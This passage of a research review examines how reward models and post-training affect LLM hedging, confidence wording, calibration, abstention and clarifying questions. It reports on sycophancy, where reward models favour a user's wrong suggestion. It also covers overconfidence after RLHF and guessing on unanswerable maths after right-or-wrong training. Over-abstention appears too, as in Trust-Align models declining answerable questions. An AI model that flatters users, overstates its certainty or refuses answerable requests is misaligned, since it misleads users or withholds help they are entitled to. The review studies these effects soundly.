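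Fein and colleagues also added a label to each answer, "confidence: low", "medium" or "high", adapting a method from Leng and colleagues (covered in a later section). A good reward model would favour the "high" label mainly on questions it gets right. The correlation between the favoured label and the model's own correctness ranged from zero for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for the top-ranked one. Even 0.35 is modest, but it shows that some reward models' preference for stated confidence partly tracks whether they are correct.

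### Removing the preference for plain answers

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If the activations for hedged and plain responses differ in a consistent way, researchers should be able to find that difference and delete it.

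They first collected the activations for several hundred answers in both versions. They averaged the activations of the hedged versions, did the same for the plain versions, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction d in the space of activations that stands for hedging. For any new response with activations h, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

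h_new = h − (h · d) d

If w is the list of weights in the final layer, the original score is w · h. The new score is lower by (h · d)(w · d), which is the amount the hedging direction contributed. The contribution from everything at right angles to that direction stays the same.

This almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on hedged correct answers, which now ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points across the five models. Hedged wrong answers beat plain wrong ones 46–70% of the time on average, up from 5–34%. The models still favoured plain answers on questions they ranked correctly, and mostly favoured hedged answers on questions they ranked incorrectly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

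Removing the direction also affected the choice among ordinary responses, changing the winner in 257 cases on RewardBench 2. GPT-5.1 rated how uncertain each response was on a ten-point scale, without being shown which version of the reward model had picked it. The new winners scored 3.3, compared with 2.4 for the old ones.

Removing a direction completely can discard useful information. Removing the directions for confidence labels raised one model's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In the two models that started with the highest correlations, it lowered them from 0.35 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to 0.10, because their preference for confident labels had been partly justified. Removing only half of the component kept or improved the correlation in both.

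### Agreement with the user

The same method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is...") and checked how often the model favoured the suggested answer. The table shows the results next to those for hedging.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Favours the user's wrong suggestion | Favours the user's right suggestion |
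|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 43% | 84% |

Even the best model switched to the user's wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions it had got right. Shapira and colleagues similarly found that agreement outscored correction on a minority of prompts. But the two biases don't rise and fall together, as the OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy to hedges and accepted wrong suggestions most often.

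Fein and colleagues found that removing a direction for agreement reduced useful agreement as well as harmful agreement. On BigBench, the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 55% to 52%, while its agreement with right suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong fell from 78% to 20%. On school maths, its agreement with wrong suggestions rose.

A check on the activations suggests why. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell hedged responses from plain ones. It scored 0.81 to 1.00 across the five models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After they deleted one direction from the activations, a new classifier scored only 0.52 to 0.56, so that direction held nearly all the information about hedging that the classifier could find. A classifier trained to tell agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one scored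 only 0.49 to 0.77 before any deletion. The reward models seem to represent the two kinds of agreement in much the same way, so there was no separate direction for the harmful kind to delete.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined raters' choices to find where the preference for agreement comes from. They used three datasets of human comparisons: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, labelled by crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote between two models; and Community Alignment, with raters from five countries. A language model rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement of the user's claim. In a check on 299 responses, the model matched the majority of three human graders 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate.

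The preferred response was somewhat more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement was harmless because it appeared where the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

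The datasets differed most on claims that a response should not agree with. For invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23 points and HH-RLHF's raters favoured it by 3, while Community Alignment's raters disfavoured it by 2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter. Chatbot Arena's voters choose the response they personally prefer, while Community Alignment's raters do a task that emphasises values.

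These results count against the idea that people simply reward flattery, but they also suggest a subtler way for training to go wrong. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters will favour agreement for good reasons, and a reward model may learn that agreement in general is good. This would explain why Fein and colleagues had trouble separating justified from unjustified agreement.

### Doubt and questions in raters' choices

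The studies discussed so far looked for features chosen in advance. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to find the features that distinguish the two responses in a pair. The program converts each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and learns 32 recurring differences, of which about four apply to any given pair. A language model then describes each difference in words, and a regression estimates how much each one changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

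In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly had a win rate 14 points lower. Responses that gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions had a win rate 7 points higher. Each of these features appeared in about a quarter of the pairs.

These preferences are modest, but optimisation can enlarge them. A 14-point difference means that the uncertain response wins about 43% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 0.28 points in Bradley-Terry scores. If the starting model hedged in 40% of its responses, training on that gap alone would lower the share to 33% at β = 1 and 22% at β = 3. The gap for clarifying questions is about half as large, so a model that initially asked them 20% of the time would ask them 18% of the time at β = 1 and 14% at β = 3.

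Movva and colleagues describe their results as correlations. Uncertain responses may also be less informative, and the feature doesn't separate honest doubt from evasion, which raters have good reason to dislike. The analysis leaves out questions with an objectively correct answer, so it can't show how raters treat a hedge on a factual question. It also doesn't show whether the clarifying questions were needed. If most of them were unnecessary, the raters were right to prefer the advice.

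Other datasets give different results. On Reddit, where upvotes serve as the preference labels, definitive and unqualified answers did 8 points better. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, responses that asserted definitive opinions instead of staying neutral did 8 points worse. In Community Alignment, presenting the answer as dependent on the user's circumstances made almost no difference. These results show that raters don't always favour the firmer reply, although neutrality on a controversial topic is different from doubt about a fact. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applied a similar method to six datasets, nevertheless singles out a dislike of uncertainty and follow-up questions as a possible source of bad habits in trained models.

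*Beyond Preferences* (2026) searched for keywords in the reasons raters wrote for their choices in HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Words about directness appeared in 14.2% of the records, second only to words about factual accuracy, at 25.1%. When people in the PRISM survey described what they wanted from AI in general, only 8.3% mentioned directness, and far more mentioned tone and fairness. People seem to care more about a direct answer when they are judging a particular response. But a keyword count can't show whether a rater who praised directness was objecting to hedges, to questions or just to padding.

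The best-known count of questions in preference data comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an AI rather than by people. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found a question in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the dispreferred ones, and concluded that the dataset signals that asking questions is undesirable. With so many pairs, a difference of that size is very unlikely to be chance. However, they also give 18.35% as the rate for the whole dataset, which is inconsistent with the lower rate among preferred responses, so one of the figures may be an error.

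The count doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it includes every question in a response and treats "Would you like to know more?" at the end of a full answer the same as a request for a missing detail. It also doesn't separate prompts that lacked necessary details from complete ones. Shaikh and colleagues made a similar count for UltraChat, a dataset of example answers used in fine-tuning, and found a question in only 11.83% of samples. This fits the suspicion that models see few examples of asking even before preference training starts.

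Preference data can also favour hedges. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) studies reward models trained to prefer harmful advice. Its harmless comparison dataset has 1,000 pairs of sound answers to medical questions, with the politer answer always marked as better. The politer answers turned out to contain 37% more hedges, about 6.1 per response against 4.4.

A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour hedges because they went with politeness in the training data, although it was not explicitly trained to reward uncertainty. On a separate set of 799 pairs, the correlation between the model's preference for a response and how many more hedges that response contained than the alternative rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

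Much of this may be due to length, since the politer answers were also 29% longer. They had 4.4 hedges per hundred tokens, only slightly more than the 4.1 in the other answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that raters who value politeness would reward well-placed doubt, but 1,000 pairs were enough to shift a strong reward model towards hedged responses. Developers can also prevent such a shift by balancing the amount of hedging in advance. Puri and Prakash did this in the two harmful datasets, where the average number of hedges differed by less than 3% between chosen and rejected responses.

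None of these studies compared a reward model's scores for a clarifying question and a direct answer to the same ambiguous request. A fair test would resemble Fein and colleagues' ranking. A question about an important detail should score higher than a guess when the request omits that detail, and lower than a direct answer when the request includes it. A reward model that favoured answering in both cases would be biased against asking, while one that favoured asking in both would encourage unnecessary questions.

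### Why a biased score may not produce a biased model

Most of these results show how often one response outscores another, but the effect of training also depends on the size of the gap. In Puri and Prakash's politeness data, their Llama-based reward model scored sound advice above harmful advice by an average of 37 points before training. Afterwards, it still scored the sound advice higher in about 90% of pairs, so a test that counts wins would show a fairly small change, but the average gap was only 3 points. With the same β, a dialogue model that initially gave each kind of advice half the time would almost never give harmful advice after training with a 37-point gap, but would still give it about 5% of the time with a 3-point gap.

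The responses in these tests also differ from those scored during training. Fein and colleagues added a hedge to the start of a fixed answer, whereas in RLHF the reward model scores whatever the dialogue model produces. If the dialogue model almost never begins with "I'm not entirely sure", a penalty on that phrase has little effect. If it hedges mostly in vague or wrong answers, training may remove the hedges even without the penalty.

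Fein and colleagues didn't train a dialogue model on either the original or the corrected scores for hedging. They point out that the starting model, the training algorithm and the way responses are sampled may affect how far a bias spreads. They also tested only open reward models with at most eight billion parameters, and the companies behind the most widely used assistants may use ones with quite different preferences.

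## Comparing models before and after preference training and reinforcement learning

A biased score does not necessarily produce a biased model, so some researchers measure the effects of training directly by comparing versions of one model from successive stages. They find that after preference training, models ask questions at less suitable times, but not always less often, and that this training can make them decline to answer more often. Training that marks answers as right or wrong has a clearer effect, as models then more often answer maths problems that have no answer.

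### Questions in human conversations

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections of written dialogues in which one person has an expert role. In the first collection, crowdworkers give emotional support to someone with a problem. In the second, teachers give English lessons by text chat, and in the third, one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. At each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave a language model the conversation so far and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and the model wrote the next message. They could then compare each human message with one that a model wrote from the same history.

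They counted three acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and acknowledgments, which are messages such as "I see" that only signal understanding. A follow-up question still sounds natural after "O.K.", but a clarifying question usually sounds odd. In one lesson, a student compared being leader of the class to being a president or mayor, and the teacher asked the clarifying question "Oh, like a head girl?" Given the conversation up to that point, GPT-3.5 congratulated the student and remarked that leading a class is a big responsibility.

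GPT-4 labelled the messages. Its average F1 score against the researchers' own labels was 0.89, where 1 would mean no missed or false detections.

In the emotional-support conversations, the human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their turns and a clarifying question in 3.1%. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of its turns and never asked a clarifying question. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did (11.6% vs. 12.0%), but it asked clarifying questions far less often (0.6% vs. 3.8%).

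These rates don't show whether a model asks at the right moments. For that, Shaikh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of turns on which the human and the model both ask a question or neither does. Suppose the human asks a follow-up in 28% of turns and the model in 16%. If the model chose its turns at random, both would ask in about 4% of turns and neither would in about 60%, so they would agree 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 70% of turns, kappa is (0.70 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.14. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. A model that asked a question in every turn would score 0, even though it would ask in every turn where the human did.

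GPT-3.5 had a kappa clearly above zero in only three of the nine combinations of act and collection. A score near 1 isn't a realistic target, because people also differ from each other. Shaikh and colleagues had pairs of therapists and counsellors independently write the next message in 50 emotional-support conversations. Their kappa was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgments and 0.48 for clarifying questions, though the last figure is based on only four clarifying questions. GPT-3.5's scores against the original supporters for the same three acts were 0.12, 0.03 and 0.

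The researchers also told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions where needed, without overdoing it. It then asked follow-ups in 42.3% of turns, far more often than the human supporters did. Kappa for follow-ups doubled to 0.26, so some of the extra questions were well placed. Clarifying questions rose only to 1.2% of turns, and their kappa was slightly below zero, meaning their placement matched people's no better than chance.

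### Fine-tuning and preference training compared

GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older-style OpenAI model, asked follow-up questions in 29.4% of its turns, about as often as people and far more often than either ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. This suggests that something in the newer training procedure suppressed these questions, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to identify the cause.

Shaikh and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Mistral 7B, themselves. They fine-tuned it on UltraChat, saving ten copies of the model, or checkpoints, at regular intervals. They then applied DPO to the checkpoint with the highest kappa, using UltraFeedback, the AI-labelled dataset in which preferred responses contained fewer questions, and saved ten more checkpoints. They tested all the checkpoints on emotional support.

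More DPO training lowered kappa for all three acts. The correlation between training steps and kappa was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarifying questions. More fine-tuning had no measurable effect on kappa.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because ten checkpoints from a single run aren't independent. Starting DPO from the best fine-tuned checkpoint also makes an initial drop likely, because part of that checkpoint's high score was probably luck, though luck wouldn't explain a decline that continued as training went on.

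The researchers also tested the Archangel models, versions of Llama 7B given different kinds of preference training on mostly human feedback. Some were trained with DPO and others with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLHF. The table gives the share of turns containing each act, followed by kappa. The bottom row gives the rates for the original supporters and the kappas for the therapists and counsellors.

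| Model | Follow-ups | Acknowledgments | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 20.0% (0.18) | 12.1% (0.27) | 0.5% (0.12) |
| Mistral, then DPO | 16.0% (0.15) | 19.1% (0.19) | 0.9% (0.10) |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| Llama, then DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| Llama, then PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |
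| People | 27.9% (0.36) | 12.9% (0.29) | 3.1% (0.48) |

In Shaikh and colleagues' figures, Mistral asked fewer follow-ups after DPO but produced more acknowledgments and about twice as many clarifying questions. The three acts together rose from 32.6% to 36.0% of turns, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that preference training reduces them whatever the model or algorithm. The doubling of clarifying questions means little by itself, because the count rose from about five to ten at most.

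The Llama models fit the conclusion better, but PPO slightly raised their rate of clarifying questions too. That rate fell most before PPO, from 3.0% in the pretrained model to 2.2% after fine-tuning.

Preference training worsened timing more consistently than it reduced the rate. It lowered kappa in all nine comparisons in the table and the rate in six. Most of the individual drops are uncertain, and for Mistral the margins of error before and after DPO overlap for every act. The pattern is credible because it holds across two model families, two algorithms, and both AI and human feedback.

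A low kappa doesn't prove that the questions were bad, since a question can be useful even where the human expert didn't ask one. Emotional support is also very different from most requests to an assistant. A supporter often asks a follow-up question to show interest or keep the conversation going, not to get information needed for an answer, such as a budget before recommending a laptop.

### Hedges and confident wording

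Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison for expressions of certainty. They gave models exam questions with varied instructions, most of which asked the models to say how certain they were. They then counted hedges and confident phrases such as "I'm 100% certain". They compared three models from the GPT-3 family, one pretrained (davinci), one fine-tuned (text-davinci-002) and one trained with RLHF (text-davinci-003). They also compared pretrained Llama 2 models with their chat versions.

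The pretrained and fine-tuned models used more hedges than confident phrases, and the RLHF models did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the preference for confident wording arises during RLHF.

This is compatible with their analysis of preference data, even though raters didn't favour confident wording over plain statements. A model told to state its certainty mostly can't use a plain statement, so it has to choose between a confident phrase and a hedge. Raters slightly preferred the confident phrase to the hedge, and optimisation could have enlarged that preference.

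The GPT-3 comparison is more informative because the Llama 2 chat models had been through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so a difference from the pretrained models could come from either. The reversal also didn't appear in every model. In the same study's survey of deployed models, the smallest Llama 2 chat model still used more hedges than confident phrases.

### Calibration before and after

More confident wording would be justified if the model's accuracy had increased to match. Researchers test for this by measuring calibration, usually from the model's probabilities rather than its words. On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence in answer B is the probability it gives to "B" as the next token.

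The best-known result of this kind comes from GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it as evidence that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when they improve accuracy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), however, RLHF left GPT-4's average accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions about the same.

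The difference between the two training objectives may explain this. Pretraining penalises a model least when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so it encourages calibration. In the RLHF objective, the only such incentive is the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40% on a set of questions, and A is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores A one point higher than B on all of them, the best solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of A by e^β, where a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. A's probability rises to about 80% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 3. A is still the model's top choice and still right 60% of the time, so the model is just as accurate as before but badly overconfident. This illustrates how calibration can fail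 while exam scores stay level, though the actual cause in GPT-4 may have been different.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points to the conversational format as another cause. Instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily destroy a model's information about its own reliability. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same maths problems. The first version imitated a larger model's correct solutions. The second learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The third wrote its own solutions and received token-by-token feedback on them from the larger model, a method called on-policy distillation. The researchers measured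 confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were on a few candidates.

They first checked whether the model's confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems it would solve. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a solved problem had a higher confidence score than an unsolved one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The original model scored 0.59 on average, the imitation version 0.53 and the distilled version 0.64. The RLVR version scored 0.32 and was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, which means it tended to be more confident before problems it then failed.

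The RLVR model's confidence was the least useful of all before it had worked through a problem, but the most useful afterwards. To test confidence after reasoning, Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, either among all of them or only among the most confident tenth. Restricting the vote raised the RLVR version's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% and lowered the other two trained versions' accuracy by about five points each.

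This is useful to a developer who wants to pick the best of several solutions, but it is weak evidence of what users see. A signal can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, and a model may have such a signal without expressing it in words.

### Preference training can increase abstention

Tülu 3's developers published a checkpoint from each stage of training, which allows a more direct test of what models tell users. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that models should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail, as when a user asks how much Prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

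Averaged over the datasets, the pretrained 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 44% of the questions that called for it. It abstained on 43% after fine-tuning, 53% after DPO and 51% after RLVR. The 70-billion-parameter model abstained on 49% after pretraining, 57% after fine-tuning, 67% after DPO and 66% after RLVR. Preference training with DPO thus raised abstention by ten points at both sizes, whereas one would expect it to lower abstention if it simply taught models to hide doubt.

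Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, to include clarifying questions, caveats, and replies that cover several readings of the request. Preference training tends to make responses longer, which leaves more room for caveats, so part of the increase in abstention may come from length. The model that judged the responses agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Over-abstention doesn't seem to explain much of the increase, because most models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered, although Tülu 3 did so more often after training on questions whose answers change over time.

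The exception is prompts that lack a key detail, the case most relevant to clarifying questions. Training made Tülu 3 less likely to abstain on these prompts than the pretrained model, mostly because of a sharp drop during fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few such prompts. If so, the model learned to answer them by imitation, before any rater or reward model was involved.

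The effect of preference training on such replies also depends on the preference pairs. *It Depends* (2025), a study of ambiguous references, trained a model with DPO on about 1,370 responses, including 30 to clearly ambiguous questions that called for clarification. On one test set, the number of correct responses hardly changed, but the replies shifted significantly towards clarifying questions and hedges in all five languages tested. The researchers consider this a drawback because such replies require more effort from the user.

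Training can also teach a model to abstain for poor reasons. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models logic questions whose answer was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, three commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect.

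The models got about 66% of these questions right once the extra option was removed, so Ling and colleagues argue that they could have answered them. But guessing would have scored 50%, and a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would do about as well as these models did. Much of the abstention may therefore have reflected real uncertainty.

In their comparison of training stages, the instruction-tuned versions of the two smaller sizes of Gemma 4, Google's open model, chose "Unknown" more often than the pretrained versions on questions that had an answer. The difference largely disappeared in the two larger sizes. In Olmo 3, another open model, the extra option raised the probability of "Unknown" most after fine-tuning and least after reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model. So training on example answers may make small models more likely to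 abstain, just as it seems to have made Tülu 3 more likely to answer.

### Right-or-wrong marking and unanswerable problems

RLVR reduced Tülu 3's abstention by only one or two points, averaged over many kinds of question, most of them unlike the maths and instruction-following tasks used in that stage. But the effect on maths can be much larger. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems, marking each answer right or wrong. Two were only pretrained (Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two were instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Every training problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

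After training, the models refused far less often on problems that have no answer, and in some cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80%. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The percentage reductions are large partly because the models seldom refused before training.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing can explain the drop. All the training problems had answers, so "I don't know" never earned a reward, while an attempt sometimes did. The models evidently learned to attempt an answer and did so even on problems where no attempt could succeed. A rater's dislike of doubt can't explain the drop, because no human or AI rater took part in the scoring.

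To test a remedy, Shi and colleagues used another model, o3-mini, to make some of the problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary quantity. In a manual check, about 87% of these rewrites were sound. Only "I don't know" earned the reward on these problems. The table compares standard training with training in which they made up 10% of the data.

| Model | Refuses unanswerable word problems | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Solves school maths (GSM8K) | Solves competition maths (AMC 2023) |
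|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

With the new mix, the three larger models refused unanswerable word problems more often than they had before any of this training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused almost three times as often. The smallest model's behavior barely changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, and it needed a mix with 30%. Since the algorithm and the starting models were the same in both conditions, the comparison shows that which answers are rewarded can determine whether a model refuses.

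Accuracy mostly fell by five points or less, but by up to ten on the AMC problems. That test has only 40 problems, so the researchers averaged over eight runs. Raising the share of unanswerable problems to 50% caused larger drops. Average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

The results for factual questions are harder to interpret. After training only on maths, the model refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions. This is impressive if it still answers the factual questions it can, but Shi and colleagues did not test any answerable ones. They also counted a reply as a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know", so a model that instead pointed out the missing quantity, or asked for it, would have failed the test.

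A later model gives some idea of how often models trained to abstain decline answerable questions outside maths. *Abstain-R1* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of abstention, then trained it on Shi and colleagues' problems with reinforcement learning. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer questions using retrieved documents, found that the resulting model correctly abstained on 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not among the models fine-tuned for abstention, correctly abstained just as often and attempted 78.7% of answerable questions.

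Models trained by a different method, Trust-Align, declined far more of the questions they should have answered. The 3-billion-parameter version went from 35.7% to 89.3% correct abstention, but attempted only 43.6% of the questions it should have answered. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training shifts the balance between attempting and abstaining without making models better at telling which questions they can answer.

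## What deployed assistants do when information is missing

Researchers need a copy of the model from each training stage to compare the stages. The companies behind the most widely used assistants don't publish these copies for their main models, so outsiders can only observe how the finished versions behave. When a request lacks important information, these models nearly always answer without asking for it first. This is partly deliberate at OpenAI, whose written policy is to attempt the request rather than ask a question in most situations.

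### Vague versions of real queries

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, measured what assistants do when information is missing. Their test, VagueBench, is built from queries that people had sent to a commercial assistant. They started with over 100,000 queries and kept the 4,930 that made sense on their own and contained enough detail for a good answer. Language models then listed each query's intents (what the user wanted done) and details (how the user wanted it done). The average query had 1.4 intents and 4.6 details.

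A language model also rewrote each query in two vaguer forms. Suppose a user wants an article summarised in five bullet points about its economic implications. The intent-vague version changes "summarize" to "work on" but keeps the bullet points and the economic focus. The fully vague version is "Help me work on this article". Since the researchers know what each rewrite removed, they can check whether a model's questions recover it. A simulated user has the missing information and reveals an item only if the model asks about it.

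Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 250 queries, using the complete version and both vague versions of each. The table shows how often a model's first reply to a vague version was a question.

| Model | Asks on intent-vague queries | Asks on fully vague queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
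| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The highest rate, 10.8%, is 27 questions in 250 conversations. A reply counted as an answer if it made a real attempt at the task, even if it ended by asking about the user's preferences. The rates therefore measure only how often a model asked before answering. The models also ran with only a one-line instruction to be helpful, whereas a product such as ChatGPT may have longer instructions and remember things about the user.

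Two graduate students judged 100 of the vague queries, and each thought that at least 96% of them warranted a question. But they saw the complete query next to the vague one, so they knew what the user had left out. One fully vague query is "Palo Alto Japanese food". The simulated user behind it wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, at around $120 a head and ideally with a private room. To someone who saw only the vague query, a list of good Japanese restaurants in Palo Alto would seem a sensible reply.

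Zhang and colleagues chose their queries in a way that may overstate the value of asking. They discarded queries that users had left vague and made detailed ones vague, so every short query in the test has a detailed need behind it. A real user who types "Palo Alto Japanese food" may have no budget or occasion in mind, in which case asking about either would waste their time.

### What a prompt brings out

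Zhang and colleagues infer that the models are able to ask questions and that post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, suppresses this ability. Their main evidence comes from changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. They told Qwen3.5-27B that it could ask the user questions, one at a time, when it thought this necessary. Its asking rate rose from 1.6% to 38.4% on intent-vague queries and from 2.0% to 47.2% on fully vague ones. This change involved no training, so Qwen must already have been able to write such questions.

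But the same prompt raised Qwen's asking rate on complete queries from 1.6% to 42.8%. Given equal numbers of complete and intent-vague queries, slightly more than half of the prompted model's questions would go to users who had already given all the necessary information. The prompt got Qwen to ask questions, but Qwen still couldn't reliably tell when they were needed. Uncertainty of Thoughts, a more elaborate method that plans questions by how much uncertainty they should remove, had the same problem. It asked on 59% of intent-vague queries, 62% of fully vague ones and 56% of complete ones.

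The extra questions helped when queries were vague. Zhang and colleagues scored each final answer on how much of the user's full request it covered and how little it added beyond that, with 1 the best score. On fully vague queries, the prompt raised Qwen's score from 0.38 to 0.50. On complete queries, the score hardly changed (0.58 to 0.59), so the unnecessary questions had little effect on the answers. They would have taken up real users' time, which the score doesn't measure.

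In Herlihy and colleagues' film recommendation task, by contrast, an instruction was enough to make GPT-4 ask selectively. That instruction was more explicit than the one Qwen received, and GPT-4 had at most four conditions to check. Some models may therefore be able to judge when to ask, at least where the possible gaps are few and obvious.

Neither experiment shows that post-training made the model less likely to ask when it should. That would require evidence that an earlier version asked more often at the right moments, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare training stages. They then trained Qwen to ask on about 90% of vague queries and only 5% of complete ones, using a method described in a later section. This shows that Qwen can learn the distinction, but not that an earlier version had it.

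### Misunderstandings in real conversations

Records of real conversations show what happens after an assistant guesses. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared conversations with OpenAI models, taken from the public WildChat collection and Microsoft's Bing Chat, with those in MultiWOZ, where one person plays the user and another plays the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the purpose of each turn.

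Users talking to a model corrected a misunderstanding or reworded an earlier request in about 23% of their turns, compared with about 7% for users talking to a person. Some gave up on the conversation and started a new one. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording something they had asked in the previous half hour.

In the data Shaikh and colleagues report, models clarified as often as people playing the assistant. Both did so in 2% of their turns, though the human figure comes from a separate dataset, MultiWOZ, and Shaikh and colleagues caution that differences between the datasets make direct comparisons difficult. Their conclusion that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify compares the models with the users in the same conversations, who clarified in 6% of their turns but had the models' long replies to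 make sense of.

The models and the human assistants differed more clearly in how much they wrote. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. This is consistent with Herlihy and colleagues' argument that scoring one reply at a time favours long replies that cover many possibilities, but any other pressure towards length would explain it equally well.

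Corrections and rewordings also tended to recur. In WildChat, 12% of conversations had one at the first opportunity, and after one occurred, the next turn contained another 30% of the time. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. An early misunderstanding may well cause later ones, but the same pattern would appear if some requests were harder than others or some users were harder to please.

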